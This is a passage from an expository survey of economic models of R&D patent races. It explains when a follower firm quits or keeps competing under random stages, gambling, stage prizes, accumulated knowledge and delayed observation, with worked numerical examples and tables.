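cT + c/h < V < 2cT + c/h

The left-hand side is what a lone firm expects to spend. The range between the two limits is cT wide, the amount each firm has to spend before it has any chance of success. If T is zero, the race is memoryless and the range disappears, so any prize that attracts one firm will also support two. Epsilon-preemption in this model depends on a large early investment that a rival can make worthless.

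If we ignore discounting and give two identical firms an equal start, the range of prizes that support only one firm has an upper limit, whatever the shape of the hazard rate. The race ends as soon as either firm succeeds, so a firm with a rival never expects to spend more than it would alone. If the prize is at least twice what a lone firm expects to spend, an even chance of winning it therefore covers each firm's expected spending. Only prizes worth between one and two times that amount can leave room for just one firm. In the drug race, a lone company expects to spend $70 million, so a patent worth $140 million would be enough to keep both companies in. In fact, about $120 million would be enough, because each company expects to spend only about $60 million when both race.

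This limit assumes that firms work at a fixed pace. If they can spend more to go faster, a bigger prize encourages both to do so, and they may spend the extra value competing. Fudenberg and colleagues mention in their concluding remarks that if two firms would work so intensely that they used up the whole prize, the follower may again quit at the start. A high ratio of prize value to current research cost therefore does not show that a follower will stay, because the cost may rise with the prize.

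### Luck that can't change the order

Many later economists associate the 1983 paper with its other models. In 1985, Grossman and Shapiro described it as a study of a multi-stage race and called only Harris and Vickers's work "deterministic". A footnote in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) credits the 1983 paper, which Fudenberg co-wrote, with having "introduced multistage patent races". Both descriptions fit the paper's two-stage model but not its main proof.

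The model with certain progress suits laboratory experiments well because players can see exactly how far each of them has to go. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) uses a version of it in an experiment where players choose between no effort, low effort and high effort until one of them has accumulated a fixed amount of knowledge.

Doraszelski's claim that the 1983 paper treats progress as certain is harder to defend. He credits later work, including that of Grossman and Shapiro, with softening the result by making the stages end at random, but the 1983 paper had already analysed such a race. Its main model is also close to his own. In both, a firm's chance of making the discovery rises with what it has learned, and neither uses stages to produce this effect.

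Judd and colleagues explain the mechanism better. They group the 1983 paper with the work of Harris and Vickers as models in which the chance of discovery depends on accumulated experience. But their definition of epsilon-preemption is weaker than the original. In their version, the follower cuts its investment dramatically and the leader wins with high probability, whereas in Proposition 1 the follower invests nothing, so only the leader can win.

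The proof shows that when firms see each other's progress promptly, a lead can be as safe when nobody knows the date of the discovery as it is when progress is certain. The follower quits if the leader can guarantee that it will stay the favourite and only one firm can expect to profit from racing. The usual label wrongly suggests that unpredictable research is enough to keep firms competing, which would mean that a follower in almost any real research race could safely ignore epsilon-preemption.

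The effect of uncertainty depends on which part of the race is random. In the main model, chance determines when a firm with a given amount of experience makes the discovery. A year of work adds exactly one year of experience, so luck can't change who is ahead before the discovery. In the two-stage model, chance also affects how quickly a firm makes useful progress, so a lucky follower can take the lead before anyone wins the patent.

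## How stages that end at random let the follower compete

In Fudenberg and colleagues' two-stage model, who is ahead depends on luck. A firm must make a preliminary invention, such as the concept behind a research programme, before it can start work on a patentable design. The first firm to finish both stages wins. They suggest that the model also fits a race with research and demonstration in the first stage and development in the second, as long as the first firm to finish both gets most of the reward.

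As in the main model, a firm either works at a fixed pace or quits for good. The first stage costs it c₁ a year and the second costs c₂. Nobody knows when either stage will end, but when a firm makes the preliminary invention, its rival learns of it immediately.

A follower with less experience may leapfrog the leader by making the preliminary invention first. The follower's chance of winning the patent in the next month then jumps from zero to a substantial level, while the old leader, still in the first stage, has no chance of winning that month. The jump can be large enough to make the old leader quit.

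### What the preliminary invention is worth

Suppose that a firm in the second stage has a constant hazard rate, θ. It then gains θV − c₂ a year on average for as long as the race lasts. If it is the only firm left, the race ends at the rate θ, so at an interest rate of r its expected profit is

M = (θV − c₂) / (r + θ)

If both firms are in the second stage, each still gains θV − c₂ a year, but the race ends twice as fast, and each expects

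W = (θV − c₂) / (r + 2θ)

If M is positive, so is W. Two firms in the second stage will therefore both stay in, and they have equal chances of winning even if one got there years earlier. A firm alone in the second stage would much rather its rival quit before catching up.

In an example without discounting, the patent is worth 100. The second stage has a hazard rate of 0.5 a year and costs 10 a year, so M is 80 and W is 40. The first stage has a hazard rate of 0.25 a year and costs 18 a year. A firm racing alone would spend an average of four years on the first stage and two on the second. Its expected cost would be 92 and its expected profit 8.

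Now suppose that two firms, A and B, start together and A makes the preliminary invention first. If B continues, each year of work costs 18 and gives it a roughly 25% chance of reaching a position worth 40. That chance is worth 10, so B loses 8 a year on average until it finishes the first stage or A wins the patent. One of these happens after sixteen months on average. B therefore expects to lose about 11 by continuing, so it quits.

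If neither firm ever quit, the winner of the first stage could expect to make about 67 from then on, and the loser could expect to lose about 11. Before the race, a firm doesn't know which it will be, so it expects the average, 28. With both firms working on it, the first stage takes two years on average and costs each firm 36. Each firm therefore expects to lose 8, whereas a lone firm would make a profit, so the race is profitable for only one firm.

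In the main model, any lead would settle such a race before it began. Here both firms enter. They know that the loser of the first stage will quit, so each has an even chance of a position worth 80. That chance is worth 40 and costs 36, so each firm expects a profit of 4.

A head start of one month makes very little difference. The leader has a 2% chance of making the preliminary invention before the follower starts. The other 98% of the time, the follower starts in exactly the same position as the leader, because past work on the first stage doesn't improve a firm's chances of finishing it this month. The follower still gets preempted about half the time, but only after the leader makes a breakthrough.

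Together the two firms expect to spend 92, the same as a lone firm, because two firms working on the first stage cost twice as much per year but finish it in half the time. They reach the patent after four years on average, compared with six for a lone firm. In the version where neither firm ever quits, all of the spending beyond what a lone firm would spend comes after the breakthrough.

### The three outcomes of Proposition 2

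Proposition 2 of the 1983 paper covers a race in which experience does count in the first stage but not in the second. The race has a single subgame-perfect equilibrium, which depends on a critical level of first-stage experience. When one firm makes the preliminary invention, the other quits if it has less experience than this and stays if it has more. The critical level can be infinite, in which case the loser of the first stage always quits. Depending on the numbers, the follower does one of three things:

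- It quits at the start.
- It works until the leader reaches the critical level, then quits if neither firm has made the preliminary invention.
- It keeps working unless the leader makes the preliminary invention before the follower has reached the critical level itself.

A small change to the example brings back the first outcome, epsilon-preemption. Suppose that each firm needs four months of preparation before it has any chance of making the preliminary invention. That costs 6, so a lone firm now expects to make 2 instead of 8, and two firms that start together each expect to lose 2 instead of making 4. The first stage is now a race for a prize of 80 that only one firm can profitably enter. By the reasoning of the main model, a firm with even the slightest lead wins it, and the follower never starts. So a random first stage keeps the follower in the race only if the stage is worth entering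 for two firms, given that one of them will lose it.

The third outcome arises if we remove the preparation and set the first-stage hazard rate at 0.25 a year for the first three years and 0.6 after that. The race is still profitable for only one firm. A lone firm would make about 28, while two firms that both raced to the end would each lose between 1 and 2. But an experienced firm no longer has to quit when its rival breaks through, because a year of work at a hazard rate of 0.6 is worth 0.6 × 40 = 24 and costs 18. The critical level of experience is about 29 months, when the higher hazard rate is close enough to be worth waiting for. If the leader is only a month ahead, both firms enter. A firm that loses the first stage with less than 29 months of experience quits, and a firm that loses it later carries on to the end.

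The second outcome occurs in the same race if the follower starts two years late. It joins, works for about five months and then quits, even though nobody has invented anything. During those five months, a breakthrough by the follower would be worth 80 because it would make the leader quit. A year of work is therefore worth 0.25 × 80 = 20, slightly more than it costs. Once the leader has 29 months of experience, it will stay whatever happens, so the value of a breakthrough to the follower falls to about 61 and a year of work is worth only 15. The follower's hazard rate will rise eventually, but too late to make up for the losses in the meantime.

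Fudenberg and colleagues find it curious that the reward for winning the first stage can fall as the race goes on. They compare this race to one for a patent that will lose its value on a known date, when a substitute reaches the market. There, too, a follower that does any research gives up after a certain time.

In the reverse case, experience counts only in the second stage. Both firms then always compete in the first stage, even if the whole race has room for only one. When one makes the preliminary invention, the other either quits immediately or sets itself a deadline to catch up, because the leader becomes harder to beat the longer it works in the second stage.

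Epsilon-preemption might return here too if firms could spend more to go faster. When competition in the second stage would use up the whole prize, the first firm to reach that stage has it to itself, so the preliminary invention becomes a prize in its own right. If competition for the preliminary invention would use up its value as well, the follower quits at the start. Fudenberg and colleagues credit this argument to Roger Guesnerie and Patrick Rey.

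### Why the leader works harder

By 1987, economists had solved several models of races in which progress is random and firms choose how hard to work. In the published version of their paper, Grossman and Shapiro study two firms in a race with two stages, each of which ends at random. The leader works harder than the follower, and if the follower catches up, both work harder than before.

Part of the reason has nothing to do with the rival. Doraszelski calls it the "pure progress effect": a firm has more to gain from finishing the last stage than from finishing an earlier one. To see why, imagine a lone firm facing two identical stages. Let v₀ be the value of its position at the start and v₁ the value once it has finished the first stage. If a hazard rate of x costs c(x) a year, the firm chooses x in each stage so that

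r·v₁ = max [x(V − v₁) − c(x)]

r·v₀ = max [x(v₁ − v₀) − c(x)]

The left-hand side of each line is the yearly interest on the value of the firm's position, and the right-hand side is the most the firm can gain per year, on average, by working. Since v₁ is larger than v₀, the first right-hand side must be larger than the second. The two stages cost the same, so this is possible only if V − v₁ is larger than v₁ − v₀. The firm has more to gain in the last stage, so it works harder there.

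A lone firm can spend more than four times as much per year in the second stage as in the first. For example, if the patent is worth 100, the interest rate is 10% and a hazard rate of x costs 250x² a year, the firm picks a hazard rate of about 6% a year in the first stage and 12% in the second.

Even if two firms ignored each other, the one ahead would spend more. So a leader outspending the follower is weak evidence of a *discouragement effect*, a fall in the follower's effort caused by being behind. Finding that effect requires comparing the follower with a firm at the same stage that isn't behind anyone.

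Grossman and Shapiro also studied three changes to the race: letting the leader license its results to the follower, issuing patents for intermediate results, and having the firms do their early research together. A patent on the preliminary invention would change nothing in the first example above, where the loser of the first stage always quits.

### How effort depends on the gap

Harris and Vickers focus on the rivalry itself in *Racing with Uncertainty*. Konrad and Kovenock (2006), in *Multi-battle contests*, describe the basic set-up as a series of small contests. In each one, both firms choose how much effort to make, and more effort improves a firm's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. The first firm to win a given number of contests gets the patent. Harris and Vickers's principal model is simpler, because only the gap between the firms matters. A firm wins by getting far enough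 ahead, as a tennis player does from deuce.

A best-of-three race is small enough to solve by hand. The prize is worth 100, and a firm's chance of winning each stage equals its share of the two firms' total spending on that stage.

If the score is 1–1, the firms are competing for the whole prize. Each spends 25 for an even chance of winning, so the position is worth 25 to each of them.

If A leads 1–0, winning the next stage gives it 100 and losing leaves it in a position worth 25, so it has 75 at stake. B has 25 at stake, because winning would only bring it level. A therefore spends about 14 and B about 5, and A wins the stage three times out of four.

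At 0–0, the winner of the stage moves to a position worth about 67 and the loser to one worth less than 2. Each firm spends about 16.

The leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder when they are level, as Harris and Vickers found. B doesn't quit after losing the first stage, but it makes only a small effort and wins the race one time in eight. In the tennis version, where a firm needs a two-stage lead to win, each firm spends about 18 when they are level, and when one is ahead, the leader spends about 12 and the follower about 3.

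This example has no discounting, so the pure progress effect plays no part in it. The leader still has more to gain from the same success, as Rasmusen (1989) explains in *A Theory of Rivalry*, because staying ahead keeps its position and avoids an expensive fight. A follower that draws level improves its position but has to enter that fight. Rasmusen never published the draft, and he says in it that a step in his proof for longer races is flawed. His result for two periods doesn't rely on that step.

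He also worked out what happens if a follower can jump straight into the lead without drawing level first. In the extreme case, where every success by the follower puts it ahead, both firms make the same effort whatever the score, so the leader's extra effort depends on the follower having to catch up gradually.

A later paper, *Racing Under Uncertainty*, makes time and progress continuous in Harris and Vickers's model and allows the firms to differ. Its equations have exact solutions in some cases, and these show a similar discouragement effect.

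### Stages without luck

Dividing a race into stages helps the follower only if luck plays a part in who wins each stage. Konrad and Kovenock solved a model of a race in which the firm that spends more on a stage always wins it. The firms choose their spending at the same time, and each randomizes the amount so that its rival can't predict it.

In the earlier best-of-three race for a prize of 100, two equally keen firms compete so hard at 1–1 that each expects zero profit. If B loses the first stage, it has nothing to gain by levelling the score, so it stops spending. A then wins the second stage unopposed, and the firms compete only in the first.

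Konrad and Kovenock then add a small prize for winning each stage, which in practice might be a result that a firm can use in its other products. If each stage carries a prize of 10, a firm that is 1–0 down wins the next stage about one time in 22. The race is still far from close, but the follower keeps competing because winning a stage is worth something even if it never wins the patent.

A follower may compete harder when it is further behind. In a race to three wins, suppose that A has two and B has none. If B wins the next stage, it will still be one behind, and A will still be almost certain to win the patent. Both firms therefore compete mainly for the stage prize, which they value equally, so B wins that stage half the time. A competes hard only when B could draw level by winning the next stage.

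### How big a lead has to be

Lippman and McCardle (1987), in *Dropout Behavior in R&D Races with Learning*, studied a race that falls between the two extremes that Fudenberg and colleagues described. Unlike in the main 1983 model, firms learn at random, so a year of work may teach one firm more than the other. If the firms are identical, the race has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the leader never quits and the follower quits if the leader builds up a significant lead. If the firms value the invention differently or one of them is better at research, the leader may be the one to quit.

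How much a lead matters depends partly on whether the research advances through a few big breakthroughs or thousands of small improvements. Suppose that a project takes four years on average and that two firms work on it at the same fixed pace until one of them finishes, with the follower starting three months late. If the project has four equal stages that each end at random, the follower finishes first about 46% of the time. If the same work is divided into a hundred small stages, the follower's chance falls to about 33%, because good and bad luck average out. With ten thousand tiny stages, the follower practically never wins. Chance then has almost no effect on progress, and the race is close to the one that Harris and Vickers solved in 1985, where the smallest lead could be decisive.

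The main results for identical firms are as follows.

| Model | What is random | When the follower quits | Who works harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and colleagues, two stages | When each stage ends | At the start, after a breakthrough by the leader, or once the leader has enough experience | Neither, since the pace is fixed |
| Grossman and Shapiro | When each of two stages ends | It works less hard when behind | The leader, but both speed up if the follower draws level |
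| Harris and Vickers, uncertain race | Who wins each stage | Its effort shrinks as the gap grows | The leader, and both work harder as the gap closes |
| Lippman and McCardle | How fast each firm learns, and when it makes the discovery | When the leader has a significant lead | The leader stays in throughout |

In all four models a small lead is less decisive than in the main model of 1983, but falling a whole stage behind can still hurt a firm badly. Doraszelski notes that when the follower works less than the leader, it tends to fall further behind. He describes the typical race of this kind as a short, intense battle at the beginning, after which the winner finishes with little competition. Within a stage, however, these firms behave as they do in the memoryless models, so a follower has no reason to be discouraged just because its rival has worked on that stage for longer.

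### Races in the laboratory

People don't follow these predictions very closely. In *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, Zizzo (2001) had volunteers play Harris and Vickers's race. Leaders didn't invest more than followers, except perhaps followers that were a long way behind, and the race didn't turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. Players who were level invested more near the end. But players generally invested more as they made progress, whatever their rival was doing, and Zizzo could not explain why. The pure progress effect would produce a pattern like that, so the pattern isn't good evidence that players were responding to the gap.

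In Kassab and Xie's experiment, average effort was highest when the two players were tied. This agrees with Harris and Vickers on the point where Zizzo's evidence was weakest.

Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, ran experiments on races with several prizes and no fixed end. In theory, a small change in the conditions should have determined whether the players kept competing or one of them settled into a permanent lead. The players' strategies changed much less than the theory predicted, and in most versions of the experiment the races tended towards a lasting leader.

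## When the follower gambles, holds on or works harder

In a race whose stages end at random, luck affects both firms alike. A real laboratory can also choose how much to depend on luck, for instance by dropping a reliable line of research for one that will probably fail but might bring a big advance. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) examines when a firm would do this. The title refers to the long throw a losing American football team makes in the final seconds, hoping that someone catches it. In Liu's model, a follower gambles for as long as it stays in the race, even if the gamble is a bad one on average.

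### A gamble before quitting

Two identical firms compete for a patent worth P, and research costs each of them c a year. A firm that works safely makes a year's progress every year. Gambling costs the same, but in a short time dt it changes a firm's progress by

(1 + π)dt + σ dw

where dw is a random shock, as likely to be good as bad. The number π is the extra progress that the gamble brings on average, compared with safe work, and it is negative for a bad gamble. The number σ measures how widely the results vary. Only the firm that is ahead can make the discovery, at a constant hazard rate λ. A firm can quit at any time but can't come back, and both firms always know the gap.

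If the leader and the follower both work safely, the gap never changes and the leader eventually makes the discovery. The follower would be paying for research that can't win, so staying in makes sense only if it gambles. A bad result does it little harm, because it was going to lose anyway and can still quit, while a good result may put it in front. The leader has more to lose from a bad result, so it never takes a gamble that is worse than safe work on average.

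For example, suppose the patent is worth 100, research costs 10 a year, the leader's hazard rate is 0.5 a year and there is no interest. Gambling brings the same progress on average as safe work, but after a year a firm that gambles is typically about six months ahead of or behind that average. Two level firms each expect to make 34. With a one-month lead, the leader expects 41 and the follower 26, so the follower stays. With a five-month lead, they expect 63 and 7. When the lead reaches about ten months, the follower quits and the leader expects 80, as much as if it had never had a rival.

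When π is zero, Liu's equations imply that the follower quits at the lead k* for which

cosh(k*√(2(r + λ))/σ) = (φ + √(φ² + 8))/4

Here r is the interest rate, cosh(x) is the average of e^x and e^(−x), and φ = λP/c is the ratio of the leader's expected winnings in a year to its spending. In the example φ is 5. A bigger prize raises k*, but slowly. If the patent were worth 1,000 instead of 100, the follower would stay in the race until it was about 23 months behind.

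The next table gives the lead at which the follower quits for different gambles, with the patent worth 100 again.

| Average progress from a year of gambling | Results typically vary by 6 months | Results typically vary by 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 9.9 months | 4.9 months |
| 6 months | 6.9 months | 2.6 months |
| None | 5.3 months | 1.8 months |

Even a gamble that brings no progress on average can keep a follower five months behind in the race. But the lead needed to make the follower quit shrinks towards zero as the gamble's results become less variable or their average gets worse. In the limit, the follower has no useful gamble left, and epsilon-preemption returns.

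If the gamble is slightly better than safe work on average, the leader takes it too, but only when the follower is close to quitting. A good result then makes the follower quit, and a bad one still leaves the leader well ahead. In the example, this happens when the gamble brings up to 16% more progress than safe work. Above that, both firms gamble all the time, and the follower doesn't quit until it is 14 months behind.

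Liu shows that each case has only one equilibrium among those that satisfy the standard equations for this kind of problem, but does not rule out others. The assumption that a firm can't make the discovery while it is behind is also strong. An extension gives the follower a positive hazard rate that is lower than the leader's. The follower still gambles, and it never quits if its hazard rate times the prize exceeds its research cost.

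The extension also allows a prize for coming second. If the total prize money is small, splitting it makes the follower quit sooner, because the follower then gains less by overtaking the leader. If half the money would cover each firm's costs, two almost equal prizes keep both firms in the race to the end.

### Something to win at every stage

A follower may also hold on because it can earn something without winning the patent. In Konrad and Kovenock's model of a race, the firm that spends more on a stage wins it. A follower that wants to win the race as much as the leader does gives up after losing one stage, unless the stages have their own prizes.

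Even without stage prizes, a one-stage lead isn't always decisive if the firms value the patent differently. Suppose that A needs i more wins and values the patent at Z_A, while B needs j more wins and values it at Z_B. Konrad and Kovenock show that both firms compete for the next stage only if

(j − 1)/i < Z_B/Z_A < j/(i − 1)

If the ratio Z_B/Z_A is at or below the lower limit, A wins the remaining stages without spending anything, and if it is at or above the upper limit, B does. In a race to three wins for a patent worth 100 to A and 60 to B, B gives up immediately if the firms start level. If B starts one win ahead, both compete, and A still gets the patent 58% of the time. If B starts two wins ahead, A gives up.

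A prize for each stage stops the follower from giving up in these cases. As in the earlier race to three wins, an equally keen follower that is two or more stages behind still wins the next stage half the time, because only the stage prize is then at stake.

This is why even a large lead doesn't fully discourage the follower. Still, the follower rarely wins the patent. The next table gives the follower's chances of winning in a race to four wins for a patent worth 100 to each firm.

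| Follower's position | Wins the next stage, stage prize 10 | Wins the patent, stage prize 10 | Wins the next stage, stage prize 100 | Wins the patent, stage prize 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–0 down | 5% | 4% | 25% | 20% |
| 2–0 down | 50% | 2% | 50% | 10% |
| 3–0 down | 50% | 0.6% | 50% | 3% |

Konrad and Kovenock say that a follower may win the final prize "with a considerable probability". In this race, that is true only if each stage is worth about as much as the patent.

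With a stage prize of 10, the firms spend least when the follower is one stage behind. Their combined spending per stage averages 110 when they are level, about 5 when the follower is one stage behind, and 10 when it is further behind. Stage prizes keep the follower in the race, but it expects no profit in any of these positions because competing for the prizes costs it as much as they bring in.

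### Wins that count for ever

In these races, a firm that wins a stage keeps the benefit until the end. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, argue that this permanence helps to cause the discouragement effect. They call a contest "exchangeable" if only the number of wins matters, not their order. In such a contest, a lucky win at the start still counts as much twenty stages later as the firm's most recent win, so early luck can become a lasting advantage.

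They compare two rules for choosing a winner. In a tug-of-war, which is exchangeable, a firm must get a certain number of wins ahead of its rival. In a consecutive-win contest, it must win a certain number of stages in a row, and one loss wipes out its streak.

Suppose the required number is two and A has won the first stage. Under either rule, A takes the prize if it wins again. If B wins, it draws level in the tug-of-war but takes the lead in the consecutive-win contest, because A's earlier win no longer counts. The next table shows how much this matters for a prize of 100, when a firm's chance of winning a stage equals its share of the spending.

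| After the first stage | Two wins ahead | Two wins in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's spending on the next stage | 12 | 21 |
| Follower's spending on the next stage | 3 | 11 |
| Follower's chance of winning the next stage | 19% | 33% |
| Follower's chance of winning the prize | 9% | 25% |

The difference is greater in long contests. Deng and colleagues prove that a large enough lead makes a firm almost certain to win a tug-of-war, even if it is still far from the required margin. In a consecutive-win contest, a streak of any given length matters less as the required number of wins grows, and each firm's chance of winning approaches one half.

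"Rent dissipation" in the paper's title means the firms' total spending as a share of the prize. In a tug-of-war, this share stays below a fixed limit of less than 100%, however long the contest is, because the follower gives up and the leader no longer has to spend much. In a consecutive-win contest, the share approaches 100% as the contest gets longer. Deng and colleagues show that total spending approaches the value of the prize only if dominance is temporary. Each firm must at some point expect to gain almost nothing, yet the lead must be almost certain to change hands before the end.

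A tug-of-war can also have this property if the score has a chance of returning to zero after each stage. Another example is a market in which new technology occasionally lets a challenger fight the incumbent again, even though the incumbent has an advantage in each fight. Deng and colleagues cite Nokia, Kodak and Blockbuster as illustrations but do not test the model on them. These companies lost dominant positions when smartphones, digital photography and fast internet arrived.

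Research towards a single patent usually looks more like the tug-of-war. A firm that has solved half the problem keeps that solution when a rival makes progress. Its lead is temporary only if a new method makes the old results useless, in which case the follower gains without having to catch up on the old work.

### Past research that keeps working

Doraszelski reaches almost the opposite conclusion about accumulated advantages. In his model, a leader can work less hard because of the knowledge it has accumulated, which gives the follower a chance to catch up. He wanted to explain *catch-up behaviour*, in which the firm behind works harder than the firm ahead, because studies of several industries had found it.

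His formula for the hazard rate was h = λu + γz^ψ, where u is a firm's current effort and z its accumulated knowledge. Here λ is the effectiveness of current effort, not the leader's whole hazard rate as in Liu's model. Knowledge grows with effort and decays at a rate δ, for example because researchers leave. Effort costs u^η/η, with η greater than 1, and the best level of effort satisfies

u^(η−1) = λ(P − V) + V_z

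where V is the value of the firm's current position and V_z is how much another unit of knowledge would add to it. Making the discovery today would replace a position worth V with a patent worth P. A leader with a large stock of knowledge already has a valuable position, so it gains less by hurrying. Its past research also goes on giving it a chance of success whether or not it spends anything today. Doraszelski calls this the "pure knowledge effect".

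A simplified race shows how strong the effect can be. The patent is worth 100 and the interest rate is 10%. A firm can add u to its hazard rate at a cost of 250u² a year, and its stock of knowledge never changes. If neither firm has any knowledge, each spends 5.9 a year. If only the leader has knowledge, enough for a hazard rate of 0.5 a year without any effort, the leader spends 1.2 a year and the follower spends 7.8, though the leader still wins about three times in four.

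Doraszelski argues that the follower spends more when its rival is stronger because the race will probably end soon, so it won't have to keep up an intense effort for long. In his full model, effort also builds knowledge for later, which can reverse the response. A follower with little knowledge may then work less as the leader's stock of knowledge grows, because it will have less time to use what it learns.

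Whether the follower works harder than the leader depends mainly on ψ. Doraszelski couldn't solve the model exactly, so he computed its equilibria for 1,458 combinations of parameters and set aside a few per cent that gave numerical trouble. Half of the combinations had ψ = 1, so each unit of knowledge added the same amount to the hazard rate. In these, the follower worked harder than the leader at every pair of knowledge stocks he checked.

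In the other half of the combinations, ψ was 2, so an extra unit of knowledge was worth more to a firm that already had a lot. This gave the leader a reason to keep building its stock. The follower worked harder than the leader at every pair of stocks in only 13% of these combinations. In the example that Doraszelski examined most closely, the follower worked less than the leader at first and more once it had built up enough knowledge.

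The gap can close even while the follower is working less, because the leader has more knowledge and so loses more to decay. The gap always closed in 68% of the combinations with ψ = 2. This can't happen in the 1983 proof, where experience never decays.

The leader remains the favourite even when the follower narrows the gap. In one simulation with ψ = 1, the leader starts with one and a half times the stock that both firms would hold in the long run, and the follower starts with nothing. The follower outspends the leader throughout but wins only about 28% of the time. Doraszelski points out that the leader can relax because doing so hardly reduces its chance of winning.

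The result also depends on adding past and current research in the hazard rate. If knowledge were useful only when combined with current work, a leader that stopped working would get nothing from what it had already learned. Doraszelski expects this would favour the leader again, but he did not solve that version. Many laboratories probably fall in between, since an idle team may still benefit from an experiment it has already started but can't design the next one.

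### The assumptions that change

Liu drops the assumption that the follower can't overtake. Safe work would keep the firms in the same order, but a lucky gamble can put the follower ahead. A small lead is therefore no longer enough to make the follower quit, and how large the lead must be depends on the gambles available.

Konrad and Kovenock drop the assumption that research is worth doing only for the final prize. Their race also has prizes for winning individual stages, so the follower can keep competing for these after it has lost almost all hope of the patent. Deng and colleagues instead relax the assumption that a leader keeps the benefit of its earlier success, so the follower may still have a good chance even after a long run of wins by the leader.

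Doraszelski removes the fixed cost of staying in the race, so there is room for more than one firm. When otherwise identical firms start with different stocks of knowledge, those stocks become more alike over time, but the follower never overtakes the leader. It stays in because it could still make the discovery first, even with less knowledge.

All four models keep the assumption that each firm sees at once how far ahead or behind it is.

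## What changes when rivals see each other's progress late

If a leader learns of its rival's work only after a delay, the rival can gain ground before the leader responds. Fudenberg and colleagues study this in the last of their three models, which grew out of a paper that Gilbert and Stiglitz presented in 1979. Progress is certain, as in the step race, so the follower can't rely on luck, and its only chance is to advance before the leader notices.

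### The model and its result

Two identical firms each need to take a fixed number of steps to make the discovery. In each period, a firm can stay put at no cost, take one step at a cost of c₁, or sprint, taking two steps at a cost of c₂. A sprint costs more than two single steps, so a firm with no rival would always take one step at a time. If both firms finish in the same period, the one that has gone further gets the patent. If they are level, each has an equal chance of getting it.

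The firms choose at the same time. Each knows what its rival did in earlier periods but not what it is doing now, so the information lag is one period. In the step race with full visibility, the leader saw every double step before moving. With the lag, a leader that saves money by going slowly may find at the end of the period that the follower has caught up.

Proposition 3 of the 1983 paper describes every subgame-perfect equilibrium of this race:

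- A follower two or more steps behind quits, and the leader goes on at the slow pace.
- If the follower is one step behind and the finish is not too far away, it randomizes between quitting and sprinting. The leader randomizes between the slow pace and sprinting.
- Level firms both sprint if the finish is near enough. Otherwise they randomize.

How near is near enough depends on the value of the patent, V. Let k̄ be the largest even number of steps from which two level firms could sprint to the finish and still expect a profit:

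V/2 > (k̄/2)c₂

Firms that are level sprint if they have k̄ steps or fewer to go. A follower one step behind randomizes if the leader has fewer than k̄ steps to go. With more steps left, the result depends on the costs. For some costs, the follower quits for certain. For others, the race may have several equilibria, and the follower may still sprint in some of them. The proof covers races of up to 2k̄ steps.

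### Why neither firm can be predictable

Suppose the patent is worth 104, one step costs 4 and a sprint costs 10. An even chance at the patent is worth 52, which is enough to cover five sprints but not six, so k̄ is 10.

The leader is three steps from the finish and the follower is four. Their expected profits from this point on depend on what each does in the current period.

| | Follower quits | Follower sprints |
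|---|---|---|
| **Leader takes one step** | Leader 92, follower 0 | Leader 38, follower 32 |
| **Leader sprints** | Leader 90, follower 0 | Leader 84, follower −10 |

If the follower quits, the leader spends 12 to finish in three single steps, or 14 if it sprinted needlessly in the first period.

If the follower sprints while the leader goes slowly, both end up two steps from the finish. They both sprint again, and each pays 10 for an even chance at 104. That position is worth 42 to each firm, before subtracting what it has just spent to get there.

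If both sprint, the leader is one step from the finish and can guarantee itself the patent by sprinting again, which brings its total cost to 20. The follower has spent 10 and is still a step behind, and its position is worth nothing.

No pair of definite plans is stable. If the follower were sure to quit, the leader would go slowly, but then a sprint would earn the follower 32. If the follower were sure to sprint, the leader would sprint too, and the follower would do better to quit. So each firm has to be unpredictable. The follower never moves just one step, because it would pay 4 and still be behind.

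Let p be the probability that the leader goes slowly. The follower is willing to randomize only if sprinting is worth the same as quitting, which is worth zero:

42p − 10 = 0, so p = 10/42, or about 0.24

Let q be the probability that the follower quits. The leader must expect the same profit from both speeds:

92q + 38(1 − q) = 90q + 84(1 − q), so q = 46/48, or about 0.96

The odds are lopsided because a needless sprint lowers the leader's payoff by only 2 compared with going slowly, while letting the follower draw level lowers it by 46. The leader will therefore go slowly only if the follower's chance of sprinting is at most 1 in 24.

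The follower draws level in this period only about 1% of the time, and it wins the patent in about one race in 190. On average the follower gains nothing from the lag, since it would do just as well by quitting. The leader expects to make 89.75, slightly less than the 92 it would make with no rival, because about three times in four it sprints to guard against a follower that has usually quit.

Fudenberg and colleagues argue that the lag lets a firm creep up on the leader and eventually pass it. In this example, the follower can draw level but never gets ahead. Once the firms are level, both work at full speed and finish together, and chance decides which gets the patent. So the follower can have a reason to compete if it may be able to draw level, even if it can't overtake the leader.

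The follower's chance of quitting hardly changes along the track, but the leader's caution does.

| Leader's steps to the finish | Chance that the leader goes slowly | Chance that a follower one step behind quits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 88% |
| 2–3 | 24% | 96–97% |
| 4–5 | 31% | 96–97% |
| 6–7 | 45% | 96–97% |
| 8–9 | 83% | 97% |
| 10 or more | 100% | 100% |

Catching up is worth less far from the finish because the two firms still have a long sprint ahead once they are level. The follower therefore needs better odds to attempt it, and the leader can relax more often. When the leader is ten steps from the finish, a successful sprint would cost the follower 10 and put it in a position worth only 2, so it doesn't try.

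### Firms that start level

If both firms start ten steps from the finish, they sprint all the way. Each spends 50 for an even chance at the patent and expects a profit of 2. If one starts a step further back, it quits, and the other covers the ten steps one at a time and makes a profit of 64.

In a longer race, firms that are level randomize among all three choices. At 11 steps, each firm sprints 88% of the time, takes a single step 6% of the time and stays put 6% of the time. Neither expects a profit, so together they spend the full value of the patent on average.

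Fudenberg and colleagues describe the typical race between level firms as a burst of research, after which one firm continues alone. That description fits long races but not races of ten steps or fewer. If two firms start level with 20 steps to go, one pulls ahead about nine times in ten, usually far enough from the finish that the other quits at once. In a race of ten steps or fewer, neither firm ever gets ahead, so the burst lasts until the discovery. The two firms then spend more than twice as much as one firm would have spent alone, though they finish in half the time.

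### Halving the lag

Now suppose the firms see each other's work twice as often. To keep everything else the same, Fudenberg and colleagues halve what a firm can do in each period. It can take half a step at a cost of 2 or a full step at a cost of 5, so its speed and spending over a year are unchanged.

When the leader is three steps from the finish and the follower is one step behind, the follower now always quits, whereas before it sometimes sprinted. If it sprinted while the leader went slowly, it would gain only half a step before the leader found out, and would still be behind.

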